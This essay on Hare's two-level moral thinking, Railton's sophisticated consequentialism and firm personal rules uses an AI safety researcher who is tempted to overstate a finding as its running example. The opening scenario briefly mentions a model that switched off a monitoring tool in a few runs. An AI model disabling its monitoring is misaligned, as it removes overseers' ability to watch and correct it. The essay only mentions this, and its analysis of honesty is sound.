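# Two-level and indirect consequentialism as grounds for firm personal rules

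## Judging by results while keeping rules

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the view its classic form, utilitarianism, in which the results that count are happiness and suffering. Consequentialism seems to leave little room for personal rules such as never lying, since a lie sometimes has better results than the truth. Many consequentialists still keep such rules, and some say they would do so even when they judged that breaking one would have better results. Philosophers have long argued about whether that is consistent. The answer matters in practice to people who work on the risks of advanced AI, some of whom think about their work in consequentialist terms.

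Suppose a researcher at an AI safety group finds that a model switched off a monitoring tool in a few runs out of a hundred, and only after a lot of prompting. A legislature is about to hold a close vote on a safety law that she believes would do a lot of good, and the law is more likely to pass if her briefing describes the behaviour as routine. She estimates that overstating the finding would have the best expected results in this one case, but she also has a rule against misleading people.

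### Consequentialism and expected value

The researcher cannot know what will happen, so she works with expected value: she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a worked example that fits her case well enough. An act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3:

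0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2 − 1.8 = +0.2

Suppose the law passing because of her briefing is worth +5, a journalist exposing the exaggeration is worth −3, and an accurate briefing is worth zero. With a 40% chance of success, overstating has an expected value of +0.2, slightly better than being accurate. With a 35% chance, its expected value is −0.2. Overstating is better only if the chance of success is above 37.5%.

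Consequentialists disagree about whether actual or expected results make an act right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the dispute with Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual results count, Alice acted wrongly, though few would blame her. Someone still deciding can only go by expected results, so the researcher's problem is mainly about those.

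Act consequentialists judge each act by its results, while rule consequentialists apply that test to rules. In Hooker's formulation, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose widespread internalisation would produce the greatest expected value. If that code includes a ban on misleading people, a rule consequentialist can call the exaggerated briefing wrong even though it has slightly better expected results than the accurate one. An act consequentialist can't, and "consequentialist" without a qualifier usually means an act consequentialist.

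On the usual definition, a direct consequentialist judges a thing by its own results, and an indirect consequentialist judges it by the results of something else, such as a rule or a motive. Rule consequentialism is therefore indirect. But Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, points out that philosophers also use "indirect" for a kind of act utilitarianism that judges whether each act is right by that act's results but recommends some other way of deciding what to do. R. M. Hare's two levels of moral thinking and Peter Railton's sophisticated consequentialist are both indirect in this second sense. Both philosophers accept that the exaggerated briefing would be the right act if it really had the best results, but they deny that working out the results case by case is generally a good way for her to decide.

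### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Their position depends on distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision procedure is how a person actually decides, for instance by following a rule or estimating results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses investing as an example. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and never trying to work out which shares will return the most. The same entry mentions golfers, who need not compute the forces on the ball to play a shot. The investor is closer to the researcher's situation, because she may have a rule against picking shares and also a tip that she believes, whereas a golfer never has a computation that contradicts her swing.

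The classic utilitarians drew this distinction. Bentham did not expect anyone to run through his calculus of pleasures and pains before each moral judgement, and Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end people consciously aim at. Hooker reports that almost all consequentialists today think the decision procedure with the best results would consist largely of dispositions to keep familiar rules against things like assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying. People who calculated every time would lack information, make mistakes and favour themselves, and others would find it hard to trust them.

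A procedure can be the best one available without ever selecting the best act. Hooker imagines two procedures that each lead to a thousand acts. One produces 990 acts with the best possible results and ten disasters. With the other, every act falls slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good in total, and most act consequentialists would then prefer it, because they care about the total rather than the number of perfect acts.

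The criterion and the procedure can therefore conflict over a particular act, even in ordinary circumstances. In another of Hooker's cases, a boss asks an employee whether he left work early the day before, which he did. He is confident that nobody saw him and nearly certain that the truth will annoy her and create tension between them, so he calculates that lying would have better expected results. But the procedure that consequentialists recommend includes a rule against lying, and no disaster threatens, so he tells the truth. By the standard of expected value, he has acted wrongly by following that procedure.

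Such conflicts are rarer than they look. Rule-breakers who are discovered usually face so much blame and lose so much trust that even a small chance of discovery can make breaking the rule the worse choice, and the researcher may have underestimated the harm when she put it at −3. But correcting a sum is different from keeping a rule, and discussions of consequentialism often confuse the two. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists two uses of its title phrase. In one, sophisticated consequentialists adopt whatever motives will lead them to act as consequentialism requires. In the other, they only take account of less visible effects, such as damage to trust, that naive consequentialists leave out. A researcher who is sophisticated only in the second sense adds the damage to her sum and then does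 whatever the sum favours, so she overstates if it still comes out at +0.2.

### Four grades of firmness

Two people can hold the same rule with different degrees of firmness. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the minimum driving age to explain why this matters. The age limit is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but a limit of sixteen does this imperfectly, because some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Any general rule will fit its purpose badly in some cases, and those cases show how firmly someone holds it. At one extreme, a decision-maker drops the rule wherever it diverges from its purpose. At the other, the rule is "entrenched", meaning that the decision-maker treats it as a reason even where following it gives a result that its purpose would not support. Schauer places these ways of deciding on a continuum, and four points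 along it matter for the researcher.

The loosest kind of rule is a rule of thumb, which only saves time. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) argued that for an act utilitarian, moral rules are only rules of thumb. He adapted Mill's comparison of such rules to the nautical almanac, whose precalculated tables save sailors from doing the astronomy themselves. Suppose the tables gave the right position in 99% of cases, and a long direct calculation gave it in all of them. A navigator who lacks time for the calculation, or suspects a mistake in his arithmetic, should use the tables. One who has done the calculation and is sure of it would be foolish to use them. The researcher has done her calculation. If her rule against misleading people is a rule of thumb and she trusts her figures, she overstates the result without unease.

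A rule with weight still counts for something after the consequences have been calculated. Eggleston quotes a case from the philosopher W. D. Ross in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought that only a much larger gap could justify breaking the promise. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but consequentialists can also give rules weight. They can decide each case on its merits and count the value of having the rule as one of them, which Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism". Suppose the researcher puts that value at 1 on the scale she has been using. A gain of 0.2 is then too small, so she reports the result accurately. She would have overstated it for a gain of 2, because she still decides by adding up values, with the rule's value now included.

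With a threshold rule, ordinary gains do not enter into the decision. Hooker thinks the best set of rules includes one about preventing disasters, which overrides the others. He distinguishes this from an overriding commitment to do the most good. A person may break a promise to prevent a death or long-lasting misery, but not to get slightly better results. A researcher with a threshold rule therefore ignores the figure of +0.2. She asks whether a disaster threatens and whether misleading the legislators is the only way to prevent it. Losing one vote on one law would not normally count as a disaster, so she writes an accurate briefing.

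The firmest grade of rule is one that is never broken in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley's 1712 description of it: the good of mankind determines what the rule should be, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule." A researcher who lives like this reports the result accurately, and would do the same if her calculation came out at +200. She can still be a consequentialist and grant that misleading a legislature might be the right act in some possible case, but she does not expect to be able to recognise that case when it comes.

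A rule is firm if its holder will not break it even after calculating, at the time, that breaking it would have better results. A rule never broken in practice fully meets this definition, and a threshold rule meets it except when keeping the rule would be disastrous.

How a person feels about breaking a rule is a poor guide to how firm the rule is. Eggleston's indirect utilitarian has something closer to a conscience, valuing honesty for its own sake and feeling guilty about setting it aside even when convinced that doing so would be for the best. He warns against picturing this person as a shopper who wants the most delicious tomato and uses colour and firmness as clues. Honesty is clearly more than a rule of thumb for such a person. But people often feel guilty about a thing and do it anyway, so this kind of conscience is compatible with any of the other grades.

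### The question, and why AI risk makes it hard

Can someone who accepts a consequentialist criterion of rightness hold a threshold rule, or a rule she never breaks in practice, without contradiction? What, if anything, would justify breaking it?

Rules of thumb and rules with weight raise no such problem, because a person who holds one still does whatever her full calculation favours. A criterion and a procedure can also differ without contradiction, as the investor with the index fund shows. The problem arises when the researcher believes her calculation, and so thinks that overstating the result is probably the right act, but still declines to do it. Smart called this kind of refusal "superstitious rule-worship". Schauer's classification also poses a difficulty for her, since his example of rule-sensitive particularism is sophisticated act consequentialism. If he has classified it correctly,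 a consequentialist can give rules weight but nothing stronger. Anyone who defends firm rules on consequentialist grounds has to show that he is mistaken or find a source of firmness outside the reasoning done at the time, perhaps in habit or character.

Work on AI risk makes this harder, first because the claimed stakes are so large. Some people who work on it think advanced AI could kill everyone. Suppose the researcher agrees and raises the value of success in her sum from 5 to 5,000. Overstating the result then has positive expected value if its chance of success is above about 0.06%, rather than 37.5%. Almost any useful lie will pass that test, and a rule with a weight of 1 will hardly ever prevent one. But the harm from being caught could also be larger. If the exposure of her exaggeration led legislators to ignore a later, more serious warning, the −3 should perhaps be −3,000, which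 would return the required chance to 37.5%.

The researcher's decision therefore depends on figures for which she has very little evidence. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that followed from failed bills, or of laws that prevented them, so she cannot work out how often either happens. A navigator discovers a bad reckoning when the coast appears in the wrong place, but the researcher will get little feedback of that kind. If the law passes and no catastrophe follows, people who thought the law essential and people who thought the danger small will both have seen what they expected, and she will not know whether her calculation was any good. She could make such decisions throughout her career without finding out how often she was wrong.

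This case is a particular problem for a threshold rule. In Hooker's example of a promise broken to prevent a death, the disaster is imminent and only breaking the promise will prevent it. The researcher, however, can describe nearly any step in her work as helping to prevent human extinction. If that description is enough to meet the threshold, she will set aside her rule against misleading people about as often as she would a rule of thumb.

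## Hare's two levels of moral thinking

A researcher who can describe almost any useful lie as a step towards preventing extinction needs to have already acquired some resistance to lying. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), an Oxford moral philosopher, thought that a good upbringing provides it. He was a utilitarian about what makes acts right, but he wanted people to do most of their moral thinking with simple principles absorbed long before the case at hand. He set out this view in a 1976 paper and a 1978 lecture, then developed it in his book *Moral Thinking* (Hare 1981).

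Hare's (1978) lecture *Moral Conflicts* begins with the example of a father who has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford. An old friend from Australia then arrives, free only that afternoon, and asks for a tour of the colleges. The father thinks he ought to keep his promise and ought to show his friend round, but he can't do both. Hare denies that the father can settle the matter by asking which principle feels stronger, because his upbringing gave him both feelings and he can't check whether it prepared him well for this case by consulting them again.

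Hare concluded that moral thinking has two levels. The intuitive level is everyday thinking guided by simple, deeply held principles, such as "keep your promises" and "tell the truth". The critical level is impartial thinking about results, which people use to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* (1976), Hare had called them level 1 and level 2.

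Principles at both levels are universal, meaning that they apply to anyone in the same position and name no individuals, but they differ in how specific they are. "Never mislead people" is an intuitive principle. A critical principle can be any length. One example is that anyone briefing a legislature before a close vote should overstate a certain kind of finding if the law has a certain value and there is a certain chance of exposure. A principle that accounts for every relevant fact will recommend whatever has the best results in that case, so critical thinking reaches the same verdicts as act utilitarianism. Hare therefore saw no need to choose between act and rule utilitarianism. People can judge particular cases by their results when they think critically, choose general rules on that basis, and then rely on the rules from day to day.

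### The archangel and the prole

To explain how the levels fit together, Hare describes two imaginary beings who each use only one of them. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no human weaknesses. In a new situation, he sees all the consequences of every option and chooses the best, so he needs no rule against lying and no good habits. The prole, whom Hare named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically at all, even with time to spare, so he has to get his principles from other people, by education or imitation.

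Hare says that everyone resembles both characters to some extent, and to different extents at different times, so they are not two classes of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes them as roles that each person learns to alternate between. The researcher is close to the prole's position when a legislator's aide phones and wants the finding in one sentence. She was a little closer to the archangel's on a quiet day months earlier, when she helped write her group's policy on reporting results, though she still lacked most of what an archangel would know.

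Hare thought that philosophy could not determine how often a person should attempt the archangel's role, because the answer depends on how far she can trust her own abilities and character. Some people apply their principles too rigidly, and others abandon them too easily. He suspected that the second fault was more common, and he considered himself prone to it.

On Hare's account, the right act is the one an archangel would choose, and intuitive thinking gives the rest of us a working approximation to it. In the 1976 paper, Hare distinguishes right acts from rational and good ones. An act is rational if it is the one most likely to be right, given what the person can know at the time. It is good if it is what a good person would do. Suppose the researcher describes her finding accurately, the law fails by one vote, and an exaggeration would have carried it undetected. Then her accurate briefing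 was not the right act. But if she kept to her principle because she knew how unreliable her judgement was, the briefing was both rational and good.

Hare also allows that an act can be good without being rational. A person might see that, in an unusual case, he should break one of his principles, perhaps by letting down his closest friend, yet be unable to bring himself to do it. Hare calls this behaviour misguided, though it comes from the best of motives. He accepts that any upbringing that makes people reliable will sometimes have this effect.

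### How Hare derives the critical level

Hare argued from the meaning of "ought" that critical thinking is utilitarian. According to his theory, universal prescriptivism, to judge that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it, much as a command does, for every situation with the same features, whoever is in which position. If the researcher judges that she ought to overstate her finding, she must prescribe the same thing for a hypothetical case in which she is the misled legislator, and for another in which she is someone the law would protect. In each position she has to imagine having that person's preferences instead of her own. The only prescription she can accept for all the positions is the one that does best, on the whole, for everybody, with equal preferences counting equally, and an act utilitarian would choose the same. Critics have doubted that language alone could establish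 this. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, argued that Hare had relied on a moral intuition without acknowledging it, Sidgwick's principle that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, also found a substantive moral intuition underneath the argument. The researcher can leave this dispute open, because she already accepts a consequentialist criterion of rightness and can use the two levels without Hare's argument for them.

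### Why intuitive principles must be simple

Hare argues that moral principles should be simple partly because people have to be able to learn them. A principle need not be short enough to recite, since people can learn things they could not put into words. But above some level of complexity, nobody can learn a principle even in that way, which makes it useless as a guide.

A principle must also apply to situations its holder has never met. No two situations are exactly alike, so it must be based on a few important features that many of them share. Hare asks his audience to imagine driving without having learned how, and having to work out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Someone who rejected all general principles because every case is unique would have to live like that. The researcher will never brief the same legislature about the same model twice, but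 she will often face people who would act differently if they knew how weak a finding was, and a rule against misleading them covers all those occasions.

People also need principles when they are under stress and have no time to think. Even when they have time, they tend to "cook" their critical thinking, as Hare puts it, to suit themselves. In his example, someone who lies to get out of trouble easily convinces himself that the lie does him a great deal of good and others little harm, when an impartial observer would see that the indirect harm is much greater. Hare wants principles firmly built into people's characters partly to prevent this. Munzer gives a similar summary of the reasoning in *Moral Thinking*, that intuitive principles should be easy to learn and difficult to manipulate. "Never mislead people about results" is harder for the researcher to manipulate than "never mislead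 people about results unless enough is at stake", because with the longer rule she also decides how much is enough.

Unlike the person in Hare's example, she would be lying for a cause and not to get herself out of trouble. She may still gain something, such as credit for helping to pass an important law. But Hare's remarks about self-interest do not by themselves show that people distort their calculations when they have nothing to gain personally.

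In the 1976 paper, Hare imagines a utilitarian archangel with ordinary human children. The archangel would implant good general principles in them rather than bring them up to calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time, information and self-control to calculate well. He would also teach them as much critical thinking as they could manage, chiefly so that they could choose principles to live by and pass on, but also so that they could handle conflicts between principles and very unusual cases. The principles they chose might change as circumstances changed.

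Hare sets no fixed limit on how complex a person's principles can be. Most people's principles become more complicated with experience, and more self-disciplined people can handle finer distinctions without fooling themselves. A safety researcher who has briefed legislators for twenty years might reasonably have a more detailed rule about simplifying results than a new colleague. She might also have come to see the value of the old simple maxims, a possibility Hare notes too.

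### Compunction and the phrase "rule of thumb"

Smart had said that an act utilitarian's moral rules are only rules of thumb. Hare thought the phrase thoroughly misleading for the principles he had in mind. Engineers, gunners and navigators use rules of thumb to save time and thought, and they feel no compunction about departing from them.

Compunction is the moral unease a person feels before or while breaking a principle. Hare distinguishes it from remorse, which comes afterwards and involves the thought that one ought not to have done what one did. Regret need not be a moral feeling, since the father in Oxford would regret a cancelled picnic even if rain had caused the cancellation.

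One of Hare's examples is set at the Berlin Wall. A traveller returning to West Berlin has hidden a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, in his luggage. Her father has already escaped from East Germany, and she has convinced the traveller that the police will pressure her to find out what he and his friends have been doing. The guards ask what is in the trunk, and the traveller lies. He is certain that he ought to lie, and he is being rather heroic. Yet he feels guilty as well as afraid, and Hare says that he would be a morally worse man if he didn't. Lie detectors depend on reactions of this kind, and Hare was glad that his own skin would show them.

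A harder example comes from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The captain of a corvette, a small escort warship, has located an enemy submarine beneath survivors in the water. Dropping depth charges will kill the survivors, but otherwise the submarine will escape and sink more ships. He drops the charges, in anguish. One could call his anguish extreme regret, since he believes he did what he ought to have done. Hare thinks it also includes some moral feeling that regret does not account for, and that we would think worse of the captain if he lacked it. Nobody can suspend the feelings instilled by a good upbringing just because a particular case calls for it, and Hare would not want anyone to be able to.

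Both men nevertheless break the principle they feel so strongly about. Hare accepts this because a simple principle is bound to give the wrong answer in some cases. A person must be able to override it in one case while still holding it for others. The compunction of the traveller and the captain, like the guilt of Eggleston's indirect utilitarian, is therefore compatible with holding a rule that has only some weight.

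Upbringing can still make a person more reluctant to break a rule than her calculations alone would. Hare's archangel implants principles that his children cannot break "without the greatest repugnance", and a researcher who felt that degree of repugnance at misleading people would be unlikely to do it for an expected gain of 0.2. She would be reluctant even if she left the value of the rule out of her calculation. Such repugnance is one way a consequentialist's behaviour could be firmer than rules with weight, which seemed to be the strongest rules Schauer's classification left her.

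Nagel disputed Hare's explanation of such feelings. He argued that when someone recoils from betraying a friend who trusts her, it is implausible that the only ultimate justification is the usefulness of having been brought up to recoil. Her reason seems to come from the friendship itself. But he agreed that the training is useful, and thought it much better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion at torture than to be ready to consider it case by case.

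### Observance utility and acceptance utility

A consequentialist can judge a principle by its observance utility, the good that results when people actually follow it, or by its acceptance utility, the good that results when fallible people accept it and try to follow it. Hare thought the best principles for everyday use were the set with the highest acceptance utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare illustrates the difference between observance utility and acceptance utility with two principles about adultery. One forbids it, and the other permits it when a marriage is breaking up anyway. The permissive principle might have the higher observance utility, since people who followed it exactly would commit adultery only where it did little harm. But a would-be seducer who is good at rationalising will convince himself that many marriages are breaking up anyway. Once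 people like him accept the principle, it may do more harm than the plain ban. Hare thought that very specific principles would tend to have the highest observance utility, but that fairly general ones might have higher acceptance utility.

The gap can also appear when a whole society adopts a principle. Hare considers a power shortage in which the government has told people not to use electricity. One person who uses it anyway benefits and, if almost everyone else complies, does no noticeable harm. But if parents brought up their children to behave like that, Hare says, nearly everyone would use electricity during a shortage.

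Estimating acceptance utility means looking at the cases people will actually meet. Hare compares this to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. Belts do harm in some crashes, such as when the car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. But wearing one is still rational if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. Similarly, a person choosing a moral principle should weigh the size of its good and bad effects in each kind of case against the probability of meeting such a case.

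Hare used this to answer a familiar objection to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and knows that nobody will find out. Hare replied that people naturally recoil, and that their intuitions are sound because they work in common cases. He argued that no sensible educator would loosen the ban on hanging the innocent for a case that almost never occurs. This reply is weaker when the stakes are enormous. By Hare's own method, a case that is a million times rarer than another counts equally if a million times as much depends on it. Someone choosing rules for people who work on AI risk therefore has to estimate how bad a case would be and can't leave it out merely because it is rare.

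Nagel instead questioned which human failings a utilitarian should allow for. He agreed that real people need simple rules that leave little room for self-deception. But Hare also fitted his principles to people's reluctance to make sacrifices, and remarked that his own might be much more exacting if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. Nagel thought this let people's natural partiality override morality. The objection hardly affects a ban on misleading people, which allows for the researcher's poor judgement rather than any unwillingness to make sacrifices.

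### An example with 100 occasions

Suppose the researcher has 100 opportunities over her career to mislead someone for the sake of safety. In two of them, misleading really is best and gains 50 units of good compared with being accurate. In the other 98, it loses 20 units each time. She is choosing between two principles, "never mislead" and "mislead only when it is best".

With perfect judgement she would follow the second principle by misleading people twice, for a total gain of 100. But suppose her judgement is merely good. She spots both of the occasions on which misleading is best, and she also mistakes ten of the harmful ones for occasions of that kind:

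2 × 50 − 10 × 20 = 100 − 200 = −100

| Principle | Perfect use (observance utility) | Use by the fallible researcher (acceptance utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead only when it is best | +100 | −100 |
| Never mislead | 0 | 0 |

She has judged 90 of the 100 occasions correctly and still done worse than someone who never considered misleading anyone. She breaks even at five misjudgements, since 5 × 20 = 100, so she needs to be right on 95 occasions just to match the firm rule. If she also missed one of the two good occasions, three other misjudgements would put her behind.

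The zero in the bottom right-hand corner depends on her never breaking the firm rule, and real people sometimes do. If she broke it on three of the harmful occasions, she would lose 60, which is still better than losing 100.

The result depends on her error rate and the ratio of gains to losses. If the two good occasions were worth 500 each and the losses stayed at 20, she could misjudge up to 49 occasions and still do better with the permissive principle. If the losses also grew tenfold, the break-even point would return to five. At the original values, a third principle with a narrow exception that allowed both good occasions and only three bad ones would gain 40 and beat the firm rule. Hare doubted that people could usually manage this. He argued that an educator who added clauses for rare cases would risk leading his pupils to act wrongly in other, more common cases.

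With the original figures, the researcher has a good consequentialist reason to adopt the firm rule early in her career, and her organisation has a similar reason to train its staff to follow it. Instilling a rule is an act with consequences, so an act utilitarian can consistently approve of it. Hare says this about educating both oneself and others.

But the totals cover all 100 occasions. Suppose the researcher correctly recognizes one of the two good occasions. Unless a single breach would make her more likely to mislead people later, keeping the rule now loses 50 units, and the mistakes it prevented on other days don't reduce that loss. Her training may still keep her from breaking the rule, although Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that she could keep such a commitment while remembering that its whole point was its usefulness. If she does keep the rule because of her training,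 her accurate briefing is what Hare called a good act, but by his definitions it is neither right nor rational.

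## Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton addressed a doubt like Williams's and Mackie's, but about love and friendship. He argued that a consequentialist can be devoted to someone for that person's own sake, and can even have good reason to be the kind of person who sometimes knowingly puts a loved one ahead of the greater good. He thought much the same was true of commitments to rules.

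### John and the tennis player

Railton begins with John, who seems a model husband. When a friend praises the care he takes of his wife, Anne, John sincerely replies that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does and enjoys helping her because he loves her. If Anne overheard him, she might wish that he looked after her at least partly because she was Anne, and not only because of a general principle about helping. Railton calls John's condition alienation. John's affections have become separate from his deliberation, and he sees his own marriage from a distance.

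Non-consequentialists can have the same problem. In a companion example, Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen answers that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen. Lisa might find this answer chilling, because Helen is thinking about duty and reciprocity. Giving closeness more weight in his reasoning would not help John. Railton thinks the problem is how John looks at Anne, and the extra weight would not change that.

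A simpler case suggests a way out. A very competitive tennis player realises that his obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. After working at this for a long time, he comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake and plays better. He still wants to win, and would have dropped the new approach if his game had not improved. He need not hide this from himself, but he doesn't keep telling himself on court that only winning matters. If that thought came back, he would take it as a sign that his old habit was returning.

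A person can care about something for its own sake even if he would have given it up had it not served a further goal. Railton explains that such a commitment gives a person reasons directly, without going through any other aim. It need not override his other commitments. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. A commitment to honesty need not be overriding either, so caring about accuracy for its own sake does not by itself give a researcher a firm rule.

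### Committed to results, but not to calculating

Railton distinguishes two views that people easily confuse. Subjective consequentialism prescribes a decision procedure: a person facing any choice should try to work out which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism gives a criterion of rightness, on which the right act is the one that would in fact most promote the good. Railton states this criterion in terms of actual results, but notes that his main arguments would also work with expected value.

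A sophisticated consequentialist, in Railton's sense, has a standing commitment to leading the life with the best results but no special attachment to any way of making decisions. She might calculate when choosing a charity but not when comforting a friend. Calculation can make results worse even for someone with plenty of time. A timid employee may know that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker may lose her concentration if she reflects on its value.

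Railton's extreme example is a demon who punishes humanity whenever people depart from Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. The consequentialist criterion could still be true even if nobody believed it. For the same reason, he says, a consequentialist who recommended one way of deciding regardless of its consequences would contradict himself. This applies to firm rules too, so the researcher can adopt one only because she thinks having it will do good.

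A counterfactual condition ties the sophisticated consequentialist to her criterion. She does not usually act for the sake of doing right, but she would try to live differently if she thought her way of life morally indefensible. Railton says that people can only try to meet this condition and will sometimes fail.

Railton's condition is about a way of life, so the researcher would give up her rule against misleading people if she came to think that living by it did more harm than good. The condition does not say that she would change course each time she thought a single act indefensible. If it did, she would overstate her finding as soon as she trusted her figures.

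### Juan's extra trip

Railton contrasts John with Juan, who says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend presses him about needier people, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He accepts that he can't always put family first.

Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed and harried, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. He could instead send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the donation would have better results, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this, and he could stay at home and write the cheque if he tried, but given his character he won't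 try.

Railton says that Juan acts wrongly, but he means only that a better act was available, and he treats blame separately. Derek Parfit calls such cases "blameless wrongdoing". But a Juan who would have sent the money would have to be less devoted to Linda. He might also be more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his lifetime. If so, Juan should have the character that leads him to make the trip. Railton supposes that one donation would not change Juan's character, and asks only which character would have led him to donate.

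Suppose, using invented figures, that the devoted Juan does 1,000 units of good in his life and makes 20 extra trips, each of which does 10 units less good than a donation would have done. A less devoted Juan would always donate, but his cynicism would reduce his lifetime total to 800. A Juan who loved Linda just as much and still donated every time would reach 1,200, but Juan cannot become such a person. The devoted Juan therefore acts wrongly on each of the 20 trips, but he should keep his character because it does more good than any other he could have.

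Railton says only that real people may face this choice, and whether they do is an empirical question. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* (Woodcock 2010) offers an awkward example, the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Nader reportedly has very few close relationships, and in 1977 he publicly attacked a former colleague for giving carmakers more time to fit air bags. Woodcock says Nader had worked for the common good for more than fifty years without burning out. Woodcock allows that Nader may be unusual, and Nader grew up in a stable and caring family. But his example makes it harder to assume that the less devoted character always does less good.

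Sidgwick wrote that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything other than what one believes will best promote general happiness. Railton thinks this was confused. The person's belief may be false, in which case acting against it may be right. Even if the belief is true, the best character for that person may include a willingness to act against it. If the researcher is mistaken about the +0.2, her accurate briefing may well be right, although she believes otherwise. If she is correct, the briefing is wrong, but she may still have the character she should have.

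### Sturdy dispositions

Railton calls a trait or commitment sturdy if its holder would at least sometimes stand by it while knowing that this produces less total good, perhaps only slightly less. Juan's devotion is sturdy, and it differs from a rule with weight because his estimate of the total good already includes the effects on his marriage, and he acts against that total.

Railton's argument avoids the limit that Schauer's classification seemed to set, because Juan's firmness comes from his character and adds nothing to the calculation. But Railton's definition claims only that a person will sometimes give up a gain. Someone whose character leads them to refuse a gain of 0.2 may still accept a gain of 200, so the argument supports a threshold rule more clearly than a rule that a person never breaks.

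Railton thought that an act can be wrong even if it comes from the best character a person could have, because the most useful conscience may occasionally demand an act with worse results than another available act. He therefore declined to define rightness in terms of character. Robert Adams came close to doing so when he suggested "conscience utilitarianism", on which people have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand.

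Railton allows one possible exception in a footnote. In rare cases, a single act that seems to have the best results might completely undermine a good disposition, and it might then be impossible to say that the act was right after all. In the example of the researcher's 100 occasions, misleading people on one good occasion gained 50 units, while a whole career under the permissive principle lost 100. Suppose the good occasion comes first, and one lie would make her follow the permissive principle from then on. The lie would gain 50 units but lead to losses of 150, so keeping the rule would be the right act. The same lie in her last week at work would still gain 50 and put no later decisions at risk.

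Such cases may be rare, which would weaken the defense of firm rules. Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, considers a consequentialist who lets a friend die to save five scientific and literary geniuses. She thinks he would act against his disposition as a friend without destroying it, because choices like this come up so seldom. If honesty is similar, the researcher could tell one exceptional lie and remain honest on the whole.

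### From love to rules

Railton himself extends the argument to rules. People can reliably secure some goods only if they have well-developed characters. They can refine their own psychology only so far, and their reasoning is prone to bias and error. He concludes that they may act rightly more often if, in addition to a general commitment to acting for the best, they have lasting motives, traits and "prima facie commitments to rules", which other considerations can outweigh.

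The researcher's 100 occasions have the same structure as Juan's trips. She cannot have a character that would mislead people only when that is best, and the firm character leads to better results than the permissive one she could have. If she keeps her rule on one of the two occasions when misleading people would be best, she acts wrongly, but from the best character she could have.

Other parts of the argument carry over less well. Anne wants her husband to care about her, whereas legislators mainly want accurate information. If the researcher told them that she was honest because honest researchers do more good in the long run, they would have little reason to feel hurt, provided they could rely on her. Railton also thinks a close relationship is good in itself. He counts knowledge and respect as intrinsically valuable too, and deception can damage both, but a rule against deceit must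 be justified mainly by its effects. Like the tennis player, the researcher may still do better to care about honesty directly, because she might become worse at being honest if she kept asking what honesty achieved.

Rules are also easier to tailor than love. Juan can hardly suspend his love for Linda in weeks when a well would do more good, but the researcher can write an exception for disasters into her rule or limit it to her published results. Because she has more dispositions to choose from, it is harder for her to show that a particular firm rule is the best of them.

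Railton notes that the number of right acts determines which disposition is best only in the unusual case where each act has the same amount at stake. Otherwise one has to compare the total gains and losses. Juan's devotion leaves a village without a well, but if the researcher is right about AI risk, one accurate briefing might do far more harm.

### Railton and Hare compared

Hare asked which principles would do the most good if fallible people accepted them. Railton asks the same about whole characters and lives, which include affections, habits and loyalties as well as rules. The researcher could assess "never mislead people" by itself, as Hare would. To follow Railton, she also has to consider what else would be different about her if she could easily mislead a legislature.

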